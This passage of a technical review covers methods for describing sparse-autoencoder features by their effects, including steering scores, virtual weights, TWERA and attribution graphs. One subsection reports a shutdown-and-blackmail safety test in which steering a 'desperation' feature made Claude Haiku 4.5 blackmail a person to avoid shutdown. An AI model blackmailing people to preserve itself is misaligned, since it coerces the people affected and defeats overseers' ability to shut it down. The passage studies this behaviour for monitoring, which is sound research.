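By this count, the descriptions differed for 59% of features, compared with 70.7% in the automated comparison by Liu and colleagues. The two studies did not use the same standard for "different", but both found some connection between the two descriptions for most features.

Joining the finished descriptions did worse than MaxAct on the input test in all three groups. Gemini may base the sentences it writes on the half of the joined description about outputs, and such sentences need not activate the feature. On the output test, joining gave the best result for the Llama features, at 55.5%, but made little difference for GPT-2. Recognising a feature's inputs and steering with it may therefore require different descriptions.

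Output tokens can also help activate features that seemed unused. The researchers took 1,850 features of Gemma-2-2B that had never activated in the sample of text used by Neuronpedia, a public database of features. For each feature, they built up to 1,600 prompts from its VocabProj and TokenChange results. At least one prompt activated 62% of the features from residual stream SAEs and 9.1% of those from MLP SAEs. In 73% of the successful cases, a single token after the beginning-of-text marker was enough. A comparison with unrelated tokens would show how much of this success depended on the descriptions. A feature that responds to an isolated token may also play no part in how the model processes ordinary text.

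### Intervention scoring

The output test only determines whether a description passes. Paulo and colleagues' *intervention scoring* measures how much better a description fits the model's text after an intervention. They apply it to *output features*, their term for features that cause a property of the output that is easy to explain in natural language. Their example is the feature for words about reputation.

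Paulo and colleagues argue that some features are simpler to describe by their effect on the output. A description that predicts when a feature is active has to approximate everything the model computes before that point, which may be very complicated in a capable model. Describing the feature's effect may only require noticing what the words it promotes have in common.

Their method starts with text on which the feature is naturally active, cut off at the first token where it becomes active. A describing model sees ten such prompts and the tokens whose probabilities rise most after an intervention, and summarises what the feature promotes. The researchers then take 30 other prompts and let the studied model continue each one by up to eight tokens, with and without the intervention. A scorer model reads a continuation followed by the statement that it contains an "amplified amount" of something,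 and assigns a probability to the description as the missing words. The score is

S = average of [log p(z | i) − log p(z | g)]

where z is the description, i is the text with the intervention and g is the text without it. For example, if "reputation" has a probability of 0.1% after the ordinary text and 1% after the altered text, the pair contributes log(0.01/0.001), or about 2.3. If the intervention makes no difference to how well the description fits, the contribution is zero.

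Strong interventions would make this score too easy to raise. Pushing a model far enough in almost any direction can make it repeat one word, and that effect is easy to describe. The researchers therefore compare features at equal intervention strength, again measured by the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions.

At layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, features from a trained SAE had higher intervention scores than features from a random one. The descriptions also scored higher than the same descriptions shuffled among features, so the scores depend on more than how readily the scorer accepts a description. Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, which measure how well a label identifies the activating tokens, so on average, features that were harder to describe from their inputs were slightly easier to describe from their outputs. This may not hold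 throughout the model, since Paulo and colleagues found little correlation in the early layers, where all intervention scores are low, or at layer 41, where they couldn't explain the result.

### Input features and output features

A researcher who wants to steer a model needs a quick way to find suitable features among thousands. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) proposes two scores. Both start from L, the set of 20 tokens with the highest values in a feature's decoder–unembedding projection.

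The *input score* measures how many of the tokens that activate the feature also appear in L. For each of 20 to 100 activating sentences, the researchers find the token on which the feature is most active. If T is the set of these tokens, then

S_in = (number of tokens in T that are also in L) / (number of tokens in T)

The *output score* measures whether amplifying the feature makes the model predict a token from L. The researchers run the neutral prompt "In my experience," and increase the feature's activation by ten times the highest activation of any feature on that prompt. They find the token from L that now ranks highest among all possible next tokens. If r is its rank, p its probability and |V| the size of the vocabulary, they calculate

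P = (1 − r/|V|) × p

S_out = P with the intervention − P without it

Arad and colleagues call a feature with a high input score an *input feature* and one with a high output score an *output feature*. Their definition of an output feature is thus narrower than Paulo and colleagues', because the effect has to match the feature's own top tokens. These are two of their examples from Gemma-2-2B, with continuations of "She saw a":

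| | Feature 9508, layer 8 | Feature 8827, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Top tokens in L | Variants of "primary" | Variants of "hair" |
| Input score | 0.822 | 0 |
| Output score | 0.000005 | 0.808 |
| With moderate steering | "teacher who was responsible for teaching her son" | "girl in the crowd, her hair a mess" |
| With strong steering | Mostly "school", repeated | "hair", repeated |

Feature 8827 has an output score of 0.808. Because the factor (1 − r/|V|) is always below 1, one token must have had a probability of more than 80% after the intervention. That token must have ranked first, so the factor was almost exactly 1. A high output score is therefore close to the probability of a single token under very strong steering. A feature that gives 20 related tokens a probability of 4% each would score only about 0.04.

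Feature 9508 shows the opposite pattern. More than 80% of the tokens that activate it most are in L, so it mainly detects the word "primary", but amplifying it doesn't make the model output "primary".

The researchers scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Features in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while features in the last third tended to have high output scores and input scores near zero. Both scores were low in the layers between. Most features were close to zero on at least one score, and only a few scored high on both.

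Those few hybrid features often promote words that commonly follow the words they detect. For example, feature 6820 in layer 18 has an input score of 0.867 and an output score of 0.215. The first token in its list is "contact", but steering it makes the model write "lenses", which is further down. The researchers conclude that hybrids may be less useful for steering, since someone who picks this feature to make a model write about contacting people would get text about lenses.

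Despite its name, the input score depends partly on a feature's output. It compares the tokens that activate the feature with the tokens its decoder row promotes, and leaves out the encoder column. The two sets of tokens can match in Gemma-2 because its embeddings are tied. In a model with separate embedding and unembedding matrices, an accurate detector of "primary" could have an input score of zero. Feature 8827 also has an input score of zero, although some text must activate it. Arad and colleagues tested only Gemma-2 models, so the division between early input features and late output features may look different in other models.

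### Selecting features for steering

To check whether the output score predicts successful steering, Arad and colleagues had the model continue 50 neutral openings by up to 20 tokens and counted how often tokens from L appeared. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 per text for all features, but 1.1 to 1.4 for those with output scores above 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random didn't raise the average. Among features from later layers alone, filtering by output score raised it from about 0.8 to between 1.1 and 1.4, so the score does more than select late layers.

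This test's definition overlaps much of the score's, since both reward tokens from L. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, provides a more independent comparison. A model must follow an instruction while working a given concept into its response, and a judge gives the text three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the final score zero.

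In the original results, SAE features did worse than several simpler methods. The table gives scores for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B, followed by scores from Arad and colleagues' own runs on the same concepts and features.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting: another model writes an instruction to include the concept | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT: training a small edit to the model's activations | 0.777 | 0.764 |
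| ReFT-r1: training one direction to both detect and steer the concept | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA: training a small set of added weights | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference in means: average activation with the concept minus without it | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features, original result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, Arad and colleagues, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

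The benchmark also included a method that selects features by how well their activations distinguish text with the concept from text without it. Although this method used labelled examples, it scored only 0.186 and 0.143, about the same as before. A feature that detects a concept more accurately is not necessarily better at producing it.

Arad and colleagues report that selecting features by output score improves SAE steering by a factor of two to three. That figure compares their selected features with the original results. But their unselected features already scored higher than those results, perhaps because they drew different instructions or because ratings by a language model are unstable. Selection improved on their own unselected features by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The selected features beat ReFT-r1 at layer 31 and reach 87% of its score at layer 20, but they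 still score about half as much as prompting.

The selection also changes which concepts are included in the average. Each concept in the benchmark comes with one SAE feature, and if that feature has a low output score, the filter removes the concept instead of finding a better feature for it. The other methods' averages still include the difficult concepts. In the random sample of Gemma-2 features, even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60%. So the result shows that some SAE features steer well and that a test that takes little compute can find them, but not that an SAE can supply a good feature for any concept a user asks for.

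Two papers from 2026 support the idea that selection matters, using different methods. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) present *Steering LLMs?* as a partial rebuttal of *AxBench*. Their SAE features come close to LoRA's score on the benchmark when a supervised pipeline selects and labels them. This answers the claim that SAE features can't steer well, but using a supervised pipeline gives up one of their main advantages, that they don't require labelled data for each concept. LoRA is also a weaker baseline than prompting.

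*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) examines the common practice of choosing features for steering by how well their activations correlate with a behaviour. Across several tasks and steering methods, this choice was not the best. Features whose directions were similar to that of a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to detect the behaviour, tended to steer about equally well. One explanation is that an SAE can split a concept among several features, so ranking features by their individual scores finds some parts and misses others. The output score has the same limitation because it tests one feature at a time.

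The objection in *AxBench* therefore holds for SAE features chosen by their labels, but much less for those chosen by their effects. In these results, however, prompting is still the better way to get a model to write about a given concept.

### Effects that output descriptions miss

A description can correctly predict how a feature changes the output and still miss what the feature does inside the model. In the toy model with a later layer, feature A directly raises the score of "are", while feature B raises it only through neuron P. Clamping either feature to a high value promotes "are", so TokenChange would describe both the same way. VocabProj would find an effect for A and none for B, which would show that B works indirectly, but neither method would identify neuron P.

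Feature 9508 is an example of an indirect effect. Its output score is almost zero, and Arad and colleagues say that steering with it fails. But strong steering made the model write "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". The feature apparently gives later layers the identity of the word just read, which they use to predict the next one. Its effect is orderly, but the output score misses it because it measures the presence of "primary" in the output rather than the words that usually follow it.

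Other features affect the output in ways that depend on the prompt. Kamath and colleagues' "opposite" features, for example, should support a different answer for each adjective. If TokenChange averaged their effects over random snippets, the promoted tokens would have little in common, and a neutral opening such as "I think" contains no adjective that could have an opposite. These features could fail every output test described here despite having a clear role. The feature in Gemma-2-2B that changes the model's confidence is also hard to describe with a list of tokens. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may work poorly for features that are hard to express in words, such as those that track a token's position.

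A low score on an output test is therefore weak evidence that a feature does nothing. Both of Arad and colleagues' scores are low in the middle layers of Gemma-2, where many features may pass information to later features without matching either the words that activate them or the words the model writes. To describe such a feature, we need to look at which later features it affects.

A high score also does not establish that the model uses the feature in the way described. A researcher can test this by ablating the feature on ordinary text where it is active and checking whether the tokens in the description become less likely.

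## How one feature acts on later features

Some features, apparently including the "primary" detector in Gemma-2-2B, affect the output mainly through features in later layers. A list of output tokens doesn't identify those later features, but researchers can use the weights to calculate part of the connection to them.

### Virtual weights

Suppose feature s has an activation of a_s and the decoder row d_s, and feature t, in a later layer, has the encoder column e_t. Let r be everything else in the residual stream when it reaches t's layer. If we ignore normalization and t's bias, the input to t is

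(r + a_s d_s) · e_t = r · e_t + a_s (d_s · e_t)

The *virtual weight* from s to t is the last dot product:

V_st = d_s · e_t

The virtual weight from feature s to a later feature t is the amount that each unit of s's activation adds to t's input. The decoder–unembedding projection works the same way, with a column of the unembedding in place of t's encoder vector e_t. A feature's list of output tokens is therefore a list of its virtual weights to the logits.

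A CLT feature writes a different vector to each of several layers. To calculate V_st, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) adds up the vectors that s writes before t's layer and takes the dot product of the sum with e_t. Suppose s writes (1, 0, 0) in layer 3, (0, 1, 0) in layer 4 and (0, 0, 5) in layer 6, and t reads at layer 5 with the encoder column e_t = (2, −0.5, 1). The first two vectors add up to (1, 1, 0), so V_st is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The third isn't included because s writes it after t reads. At an activation of 2, s adds 3 to t's input. If t needs an input of 4 to become active, s can't activate it alone.

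The virtual weight covers only the direct effect of feature s on feature t through the residual stream at one token position. Feature s can also affect t through attention heads that copy its output to another position, or by changing features in the layers between s and t. Calculating how s affects where the heads attend requires the query and key calculations described earlier.

### Large weights between unrelated features

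A model's features far outnumber the dimensions of its residual stream, so they can't all be perpendicular, and almost every pair has a nonzero virtual weight. Some of these weights are large by chance alone. In a stream with 1,000 dimensions, the dot product of two random unit vectors is typically about 0.03 in absolute value. If one feature writes along a random unit vector and 10 million later features each read along their own random unit vector, about 20 of them will have a virtual weight above 0.15 in absolute value. Real features don't point in random directions, but they also have to fit into a limited number of dimensions.

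Even a large virtual weight between two features has no effect on ordinary text if the features are never active together. Either the source is inactive and adds nothing, or the target stays inactive despite what the source adds. Ameisen and colleagues call this problem *interference*. In their example from an 18-layer research model, many of the largest virtual weights of a feature labelled "Say a game name" lead to features with no clear connection to games.

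They also sampled 1,000 features and compared their virtual weights with their activations on about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant share connected features that were never active together in those tokens. This suggests interference but doesn't prove it, because some of those pairs may be active together in other text.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found a clearer case in a one-layer, 2.9-million-parameter transformer they trained. The model can complete words such as "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". Yet the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" to any next token is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. The weight connects one token to another, so a badly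 trained SAE or transcoder can't have caused it.

The weight does little damage because other paths through the model lower the score of "utions". Turner, Wu and Batson measure both a weight's *effectiveness*, which is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, and its *helpfulness*, which is how much the model's loss rises without it. The weight to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", and its helpfulness is negative.

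Large weights are sometimes informative. In the same model, a feature for Chinese text has its largest virtual weights to a Chinese full stop and to the first bytes of Chinese characters, and these weights are among its most helpful. Across the model, however, a weight's size was a poor guide to how much it helped. When Turner and colleagues removed the least effective 70% of the virtual weights, the loss rose by only about 0.01, from 3.38. Removing the smallest weights instead raised the loss much more at every level of pruning. Reading a feature's role from its largest virtual weights may therefore give the right answer or a meaningless one, and the weights alone don't show which.

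### Weighting connections by joint activity

One remedy is to study only the features that are active in a narrow domain. Ameisen and colleagues did this for additions of two numbers below 100, keeping the features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 possible prompts. Most of the connections that remained were easy to interpret. For ordinary text, they adjust each virtual weight by how the two features are active together. They call the result *target-weighted expected residual attribution* (TWERA):

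TWERA_st = (E[a_t a_s] / E[a_t]) × V_st

Here E is the average over all tokens in a corpus. The fraction is the average activation of the source s, weighting each token by the activation of the target t. If s is usually strong where t is strong, the fraction is large. If the two are never active together, the fraction and TWERA are both zero.

A simpler version, *expected residual attribution* (ERA), uses the average of s over the corpus but counts s as zero wherever t is inactive:

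ERA_st = E[a_s, where t is active] × V_st

ERA gives a weakly active target the same weight as a strongly active one. Ameisen and colleagues prefer TWERA, which gives weak activations less weight, because weak activations often have several unrelated meanings.

An example shows how the three measures can disagree. Suppose an early feature for the word "green" has a virtual weight of 1 to a later feature for naming colours and a virtual weight of 2 to one for Russian surnames. These are their activations on a corpus of four tokens:

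| | "Green" feature | Colour-naming feature | Surname feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Token 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Token 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Token 4 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The strengths of the two connections are then:

| | To colour naming | To surnames |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual weight | 1 | 2 |
| ERA | (4 + 2)/4 × 1 = 1.5 | 4/4 × 2 = 2 |
| TWERA | (4 × 3 + 2 × 1)/(3 + 1) × 1 = 3.5 | (4 × 1 + 0 × 7)/(1 + 7) × 2 = 1 |

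The virtual weight and ERA both rank the surname feature first. TWERA reverses the ranking because the surname feature is active with "green" only once, and weakly. Adding a thousand tokens on which all three features are inactive would shrink both ERA values but leave TWERA unchanged, so a target doesn't get a low TWERA just because it is rare.

When Ameisen and colleagues ranked the connections of "Say a game name" by TWERA, many more of the top ones made sense. A feature for ultimate frisbee and a second "Say a game name" feature stayed near the top, while many unrelated concepts dropped out. But the researchers judged the connections by whether they looked sensible, and a model could use a connection that looks strange.

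### What TWERA misses or exaggerates

TWERA relies partly on correlational evidence, which virtual weights avoid. If a third feature often activates two others together, the pair can have a high TWERA despite a tiny virtual weight between them. For example, a virtual weight of 0.05 multiplied by a factor of 10 gives 0.5, more than a virtual weight of 1 multiplied by 0.4. Ameisen and colleagues found many such cases and concluded that TWERA changes which connections count as important, in addition to removing interference.

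*Circuit Insights* (2025) raises the related objection that TWERA depends on the dataset used to measure joint activity, which makes it unreliable as a purely weight-based method. This is a real drawback, but using only weights has the interference problem. TWERA seems better suited to finding connections worth testing than to measuring their strength. TWERA also covers only the residual stream path and leaves out anything that attention copies between positions.

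TWERA is particularly poor at capturing inhibition. If s reliably switches t off, the two are never active together, so TWERA is zero even though the connection matters a great deal. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for well-known people suppress features that lead the model to say it can't answer. Ranking connections by TWERA would tend to hide this suppression when it is most effective.

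One feature in the one-layer model is most active on line breaks in code. Its largest positive virtual weights come from positions in the text, but an opposing input through attention cancels most of their variation. Turner and colleagues found that attention to words such as "public" signals that the text is code, while strong negative weights from other whitespace tokens keep the feature mostly inactive on them. Someone who looked only at the inputs that increase the feature's activation would miss why it distinguishes line breaks from spaces.

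### Attribution graphs

Virtual weights and TWERA describe a connection in general. An *attribution graph* describes the connections on a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build one by replacing the model's MLP layers with a CLT, adding back the CLT's reconstruction errors, and fixing the attention patterns and normalization factors at their values on that prompt. The nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the errors and the most likely output tokens. The edge from feature s to feature t is

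A_st = a_s × w_st

where w_st adds up every linear path from s to t, including paths through attention heads. With the attention patterns fixed, t's input is simply the sum of the edges that lead to it, apart from any bias.

| | Calculated from | Applies to | Includes copying by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual weight | Weights | Any text | No |
| TWERA | Weights and activations on a corpus | The average over that corpus | No |
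| Edge in an attribution graph | Weights, activations and attention patterns on one prompt | That prompt | Yes, with fixed attention patterns |

A connection with a virtual weight of 1.5 adds 3 to the target's input on a prompt where the source's activation is 2, but only 0.15 on a prompt where it is 0.1. Attribution graphs show this difference, while TWERA gives one number for both prompts. But an edge in a single graph may be strong only because the prompt is unusual.

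One example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". The graph contains features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". These promote features for saying the letters D, A and G in the right positions, which in turn promote a feature for saying "DAG". To test this, the researchers set the activations of each group of features to the negative of their original values. Inhibiting the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" suppressed the features for saying "DA".

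In a broader test, the researchers ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and recorded how the activations of later features changed. The influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with these changes. This is good agreement, but some of it is expected because attention was frozen in both the graph and the experiment, which makes direct effects between features almost certain to match. The test mainly shows whether an effect on one feature carries over to the next.

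An attribution graph is also better evidence for a single step than for a long chain. When the researchers made the same change in the original model and in its CLT-based copy, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. And because the graph shows only active features, it can't explain an answer that depends on a feature having been switched off, unless a researcher adds that feature by hand.

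### "Say X" features

A feature that promotes a specific next token X, such as the one for saying "DAG", is called a *"say X" feature*. A feature that detects "green" is active on the word itself, whereas a "say green" feature is active at the position just before the model writes it. If a labeller looks only at the tokens on which a "say green" feature is active, the examples may seem to have little in common, because the word they share comes next.

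These labels can be too broad. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each "say during" feature was active on only some, and features from larger CLTs tended to be less general. Each "say during" feature may represent a particular kind of context in which "during" is likely.

Ablating a single "say during" feature, which promotes the word "during", gives a result that is hard to interpret. If the model still writes "during", another feature may have promoted it, and on a different prompt the first feature may not be active. Ameisen and colleagues therefore group related features and intervene on the whole group. The groups make the graphs easier to read, but researchers choose them by hand, partly based on the role they think the features have on that prompt.

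### Two features for "green"

Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary results from Anthropic, used downstream features to distinguish features that look alike by the usual measures. They asked a model what colour grass is and found two middle-layer CLT features active on the same token of the question. Both activated on code that mentions green, and both promoted tokens related to green. A researcher could easily conclude that both helped produce the answer.

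Inhibiting one of the two features changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other left it unchanged. Their downstream features, ranked by TWERA, may explain the difference. The feature that had no effect leads mainly to features for *hex codes*, the six-character codes that represent colours on web pages. One of these predicts the next digits of a hex code, and another detects code that uses a hex code to set a colour. The feature that changed the answer leads to features for naming colours in several languages and in code, including a "say green" feature.

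If this explanation is right, the hex feature should matter when the answer is a hex code. Goel and colleagues tested this by asking for the hex value of green. Inhibiting the hex feature changed the answer from 00FF00, which is green, to 0000FF, which is blue. This is stronger evidence than the first result because it confirms a specific effect that neither the activating examples nor the output tokens had suggested. Goel and colleagues don't report what inhibiting the colour-naming feature does on the second prompt, so that feature may matter for both answers.

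They found a similar pattern when they asked for the colour of a sapphire. Three features looked as if they could be related to blue:

- One leads to features for naming the colour blue. Inhibiting it changed the answer from "blue" to "red".
- One leads to features for colour values given as amounts of red, green and blue. Its activating examples look blue-related at first, but Goel and colleagues concluded that it represents the three colours as a set.
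- One has activating examples and downstream features about colours in general.

Inhibiting either of the last two didn't change the answer. For the second feature, the downstream list helped the researchers reinterpret examples they already had. They might have reached the same conclusion by reading those examples more carefully.

### Ranking features in ten groups

To test the method beyond these examples, Goel and colleagues collected ten groups of three to five features. The features in each group had similar activating examples and output tokens, but inhibiting only one of them changed the model's behaviour on a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to be the one that changed the behaviour. It did this twice for each possible position of the correct feature in the list, so that the order wouldn't affect the average.

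The researchers scored each ranking by the correct feature's *normalized rank*:

(predicted rank − 1) / (number of features − 1)

A score of 0 means the correct feature came first, and 1 means it came last. A random ranking gives 0.5 on average.

| Information about each feature | Normalized rank |
|---|---|
| Activating examples | 0.457 |
| Activating examples and output tokens | 0.446 |
| Activating examples and downstream features | 0.381 |
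| All three | 0.355 |

Downstream features helped more than output tokens, but the rankings were still far from reliable. In a group of five, a score of 0.457 corresponds to an average position of 2.8 and a score of 0.355 to 2.4, while guessing gives an average of 3.

The main weakness is that there are only ten groups. If the correct feature had moved from last place to first in one of them, the average would have improved by about 0.1, the whole difference between the first and last rows. Repeating the rankings reduces the noise from the order of the features, but doesn't make up for having so few groups. Anthropic asks readers to treat these results like preliminary experiments that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

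The comparison is also limited because Goel and colleagues chose groups of features whose activating examples and output tokens looked alike, so this information was bound to help little in telling them apart. The test suggests that downstream features can add information when the usual descriptions don't distinguish the candidates, but it doesn't show that downstream features are more informative than those descriptions for a typical feature.

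The improvement has another possible explanation. TWERA depends on which features are active together, so a list of downstream features also contains information about the text on which a feature is active. The hex feature's list might have helped simply by showing that the feature is active near hex codes. Researchers could test this by giving Opus a second list, of later features that are often active with the candidate, ranked without the virtual weights. If that list worked equally well, the improvement would come from a better description of the input.

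### "Desperation" features in a blackmail test

Goel and colleagues also applied the method to a safety test in which an AI assistant discovers that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. The assistant could blackmail that person to prevent the shutdown. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part.

The researchers found several features related to desperation, with similar activating examples and output tokens. One had downstream features that suggested experiencing desperation and acting on it, while the others led to features for discussing it. When the researchers steered each feature upwards, only the first made the model resort to blackmail.

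This could be useful for monitoring, because it narrows a list of similar features to the one most likely to affect behaviour. However, the experiment only shows that raising this feature can produce blackmail. Haiku 4.5 normally refuses to blackmail, so the experiment couldn't show whether the feature contributes to blackmail that occurs without steering. The steering could also have worked by making the model less likely to recognise the test. Ablating the feature in cases where a model blackmails without steering would better test whether the behaviour depends on it.

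### Looking for absorption in shared effects

Downstream effects might also reveal absorption for concepts that, unlike "starts with S", have no ready list of examples. Two features involved in absorption should be recognisable because they affect some of the same later features but are never active on the same token.

In the example of "short", the absorbing feature writes s + w, while the general feature writes s on other words that begin with S. Suppose a later SAE has one feature that reads s and another that reads w. The effects of ablation are then:

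| Ablated feature | Drop in input to later "starts with S" feature | Drop in input to later "short" feature |
|---|---|---|
| "Short", which has absorbed "starts with S" | 1 | 1 |
| "Starts with S" | 1 | 0 |

The cosine similarity of the two rows is 0.71, although the ablated features are never active together. A program could search for such pairs without using interpretations of the features.

An informal project tried this on SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, and it did not work well. Some of the pairs it found had no apparent relation. Others had never been active together in about a million prompts, but became active together on a prompt written for the purpose. A third kind were features for single tokens from the same phrase. For example, features for "Barack" and "Obama" would have similar effects and could never be active on the same token, but neither has absorbed the other. Pairs that looked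 like absorption had both high and low similarity scores, so no threshold could separate them from the rest.

The approach could also miss absorption if the later SAE has the same absorption as the earlier one. The later SAE's "short" feature would then read the combined direction, and its general feature would be inactive on "short". Ablating the two earlier features would affect two different later features, so there would be no shared effect to find. Similar effects are a reason to examine two features more closely, but they do not establish absorption by themselves.

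### Inferring causal links from activations

Some researchers try to find causal links between features without interventions or virtual weights. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, train an autoencoder on activations from one layer and learn the links between its features at the same time. They assume that the activation of feature i at token t is

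z_i(t) = Σ B_ij(τ) z_j(t − τ) + Σ M_ij z_j(t) + ε_i(t)

The first sum covers features at earlier tokens, where τ is the distance in tokens, and the second covers other features at the same token. The term ε_i(t) is whatever neither sum explains. In this method, a nonzero B_ij(τ) counts as a delayed causal link from feature j to feature i.

Song and colleagues prove that their method can recover the correct structure under certain assumptions, including these:

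- All effects are linear, so doubling a feature's activation doubles its effect.
- The unexplained parts of the features are independent of one another and over time. A hidden common cause of two features would violate this.
- These unexplained parts don't follow a normal distribution. If they did, a rotated set of features could fit the data equally well.
- Links between features at the same token never form a loop.
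- Each feature has few links, and features linked at the same token don't have exactly the same causes at earlier tokens.

On artificial data that met such assumptions, the recovered variables correlated at about 0.9 with the true ones, even with around 1,000 dimensions. Similar methods ran out of memory or failed at far smaller sizes. On Pythia-160M, the method found a link from features for nationalities, such as "Japanese", to features for the nouns that follow them, with a coefficient of 0.81. In legal text, it found a link from "appeals" to "affirmed", the word a higher court typically uses when it upholds a decision.

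These links make sense as patterns in text, but they can't be direct effects of one feature on another inside the model, because a transformer computes each layer at every position from the layer before it. If researchers ablated the "appeals" feature in one layer while the model processed a fixed text, only later layers could change, so the "affirmed" feature in the same layer would stay the same. The link must therefore reflect something else, such as the wording of legal documents or computation in earlier layers that affects both features. Song and colleagues used steering to check what the features represent, but not to test the links between them.

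*Beyond the Black Box* (2025) applies a similar idea to an image generator. It trains SAEs at different noise levels, which correspond to stages in turning random noise into a picture. For each image, it records which features are among the most active, but not their exact strengths. It then uses the PC algorithm, a standard method that first links every pair of variables, then removes a link if the two are statistically independent after accounting for others. The generator passes through the noise levels in order, so a feature at one stage could affect a feature at the next. But the standard PC algorithm assumes that no hidden variable affects two of the recorded ones, and a set of SAE features almost certainly leaves some variables out.

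These methods make further assumptions about the model, so the proof by Guo and colleagues doesn't rule them out. But the methods' conclusions are only as reliable as those assumptions, and language models clearly violate linearity. In a later post, *Understanding Language Models 2*, Song (2026) recommends first checking that different training runs find the same features, then inferring links, then testing those links with interventions. This treats inferred links as hypotheses about the model, which seems right.

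### Labels for downstream features

Describing a feature by its downstream features requires labels for those features too. Researchers usually label them by their activating examples, so the description still relies on correlational evidence. For example, the claim that a "green" feature leads to features about hex codes depends on whether the hex code features are labeled correctly.

The problem is most serious when the text that activates a feature doesn't clearly show the distinction that matters. Interpreting the blackmail test depends on telling features for acting on desperation apart from features for describing it. Both kinds could be active on similar text, as the candidate features were.

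Ameisen and colleagues made this kind of mistake even with simple arithmetic. One feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They first thought it represented a sum ending in 5, because a 5 followed in its activating examples. That label would have put the feature at the wrong step of the calculation, since features for the numbers being added feed into features for the sum. They could correct the label because they could record the feature's activation on all 10,000 additions in the domain. No comparable list of inputs exists for desperation or for most other concepts.

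In principle, researchers could also label each downstream feature by its own downstream features and continue until they reach the logits, which correspond to known tokens. This works best for features near the output, such as "say green". For a feature in the middle layers, the chain may be long, and each step can add errors from interference or miss effects that pass through attention. Using many downstream features reduces the effect of any one wrong label if the errors are unrelated, but not if the labelling method makes the same mistake for all of them.

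Interventions can test the result without relying on these labels. When Goel and colleagues inhibited the hex feature, the model's answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF. They had used the labels of the downstream features to choose which question to ask, but the labels did not affect the answer. If the answer had stayed at 00FF00, that would have been evidence against their interpretation, however convincing the list of downstream features looked.

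## Features whose effects follow grammar: the case of number agreement

A feature's effect is easier to check when researchers know in advance what the output should be. After "The keys near the cabinet", a present-tense verb has to be plural. If a feature carries the grammatical number of "keys" to the verb, changing the feature should turn "are" into "is" and "have" into "has" without changing which verb the model predicts. Solinsky and Pakhomov followed this effect through Pythia-70M, from the features on the noun to the features that determine the verb form.

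### Sentences that differ in one noun

Solinsky and Pakhomov used four sets of sentence openings, three of them from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of agreement in the same model. They wrote the fourth, a set of 200 longer pairs, using ChatGPT and manual editing.

| Set | Example | The next verb agrees with |
|---|---|---|
| nounpp | The man in the park | man |
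| rc | The man that the dog sees | man |
| within_rc | The man that the dog | dog |
| long_rc | The birds that he's out in the woods looking for | birds |

Each opening has a singular and a plural version, which differ only in the noun that the next verb must agree with. All openings in a set have the same number of tokens, so the position of this noun is the same throughout the set, as is the position of the final token.

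The SAEs decompose what each attention and MLP layer adds to the residual stream, and separate SAEs cover the embedding and unembedding matrices. A feature's name gives its location, with layers numbered from zero, so 0:mlp:134 is feature 134 in the first layer's MLP output, and 5:attn:966 is feature 966 in the last layer's attention output. The prefix "we" refers to the embedding and "wu" to the unembedding.

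### Finding features that separate singular from plural

The search starts with activations. For each feature, Solinsky and Pakhomov compared its values on the plural versions with its values on the singular ones, using a statistic called *Cliff's delta*:

δ = (share of plural–singular pairs where the plural value is higher) − (share where the singular value is higher)

Suppose a feature has values of 3, 4 and 5 on three plural openings and 0, 1 and 3.5 on three singular ones. Of the nine possible pairs, the plural value is higher in eight and the singular value in one, so δ is (8 − 1)/9, or about 0.78. A δ of 1 or −1 means the two groups don't overlap. Features needed a δ above 0.7 or below −0.7 to stay in the search.

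This step was correlational, so it also kept features that mark plural nouns but have little effect on the verb. A second check, which took less compute, used gradients to keep the features most likely to affect the verb at each position. The researchers then ran interventions on the remaining candidates.

### Scoring the choice of verb form

To measure effects on agreement, Solinsky and Pakhomov used 367 verb pairs to calculate how strongly the model prefers singular verbs. Comparing only "is" with "are" would be risky because these words also begin forms such as "is running", so a feature that promotes this tense could look like a number feature. They chose verbs whose two forms are both single lowercase tokens in Pythia's vocabulary, and left out words such as "houses" that are often nouns.

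For each pair, they take the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

ln(P(singular form) / P(plural form))

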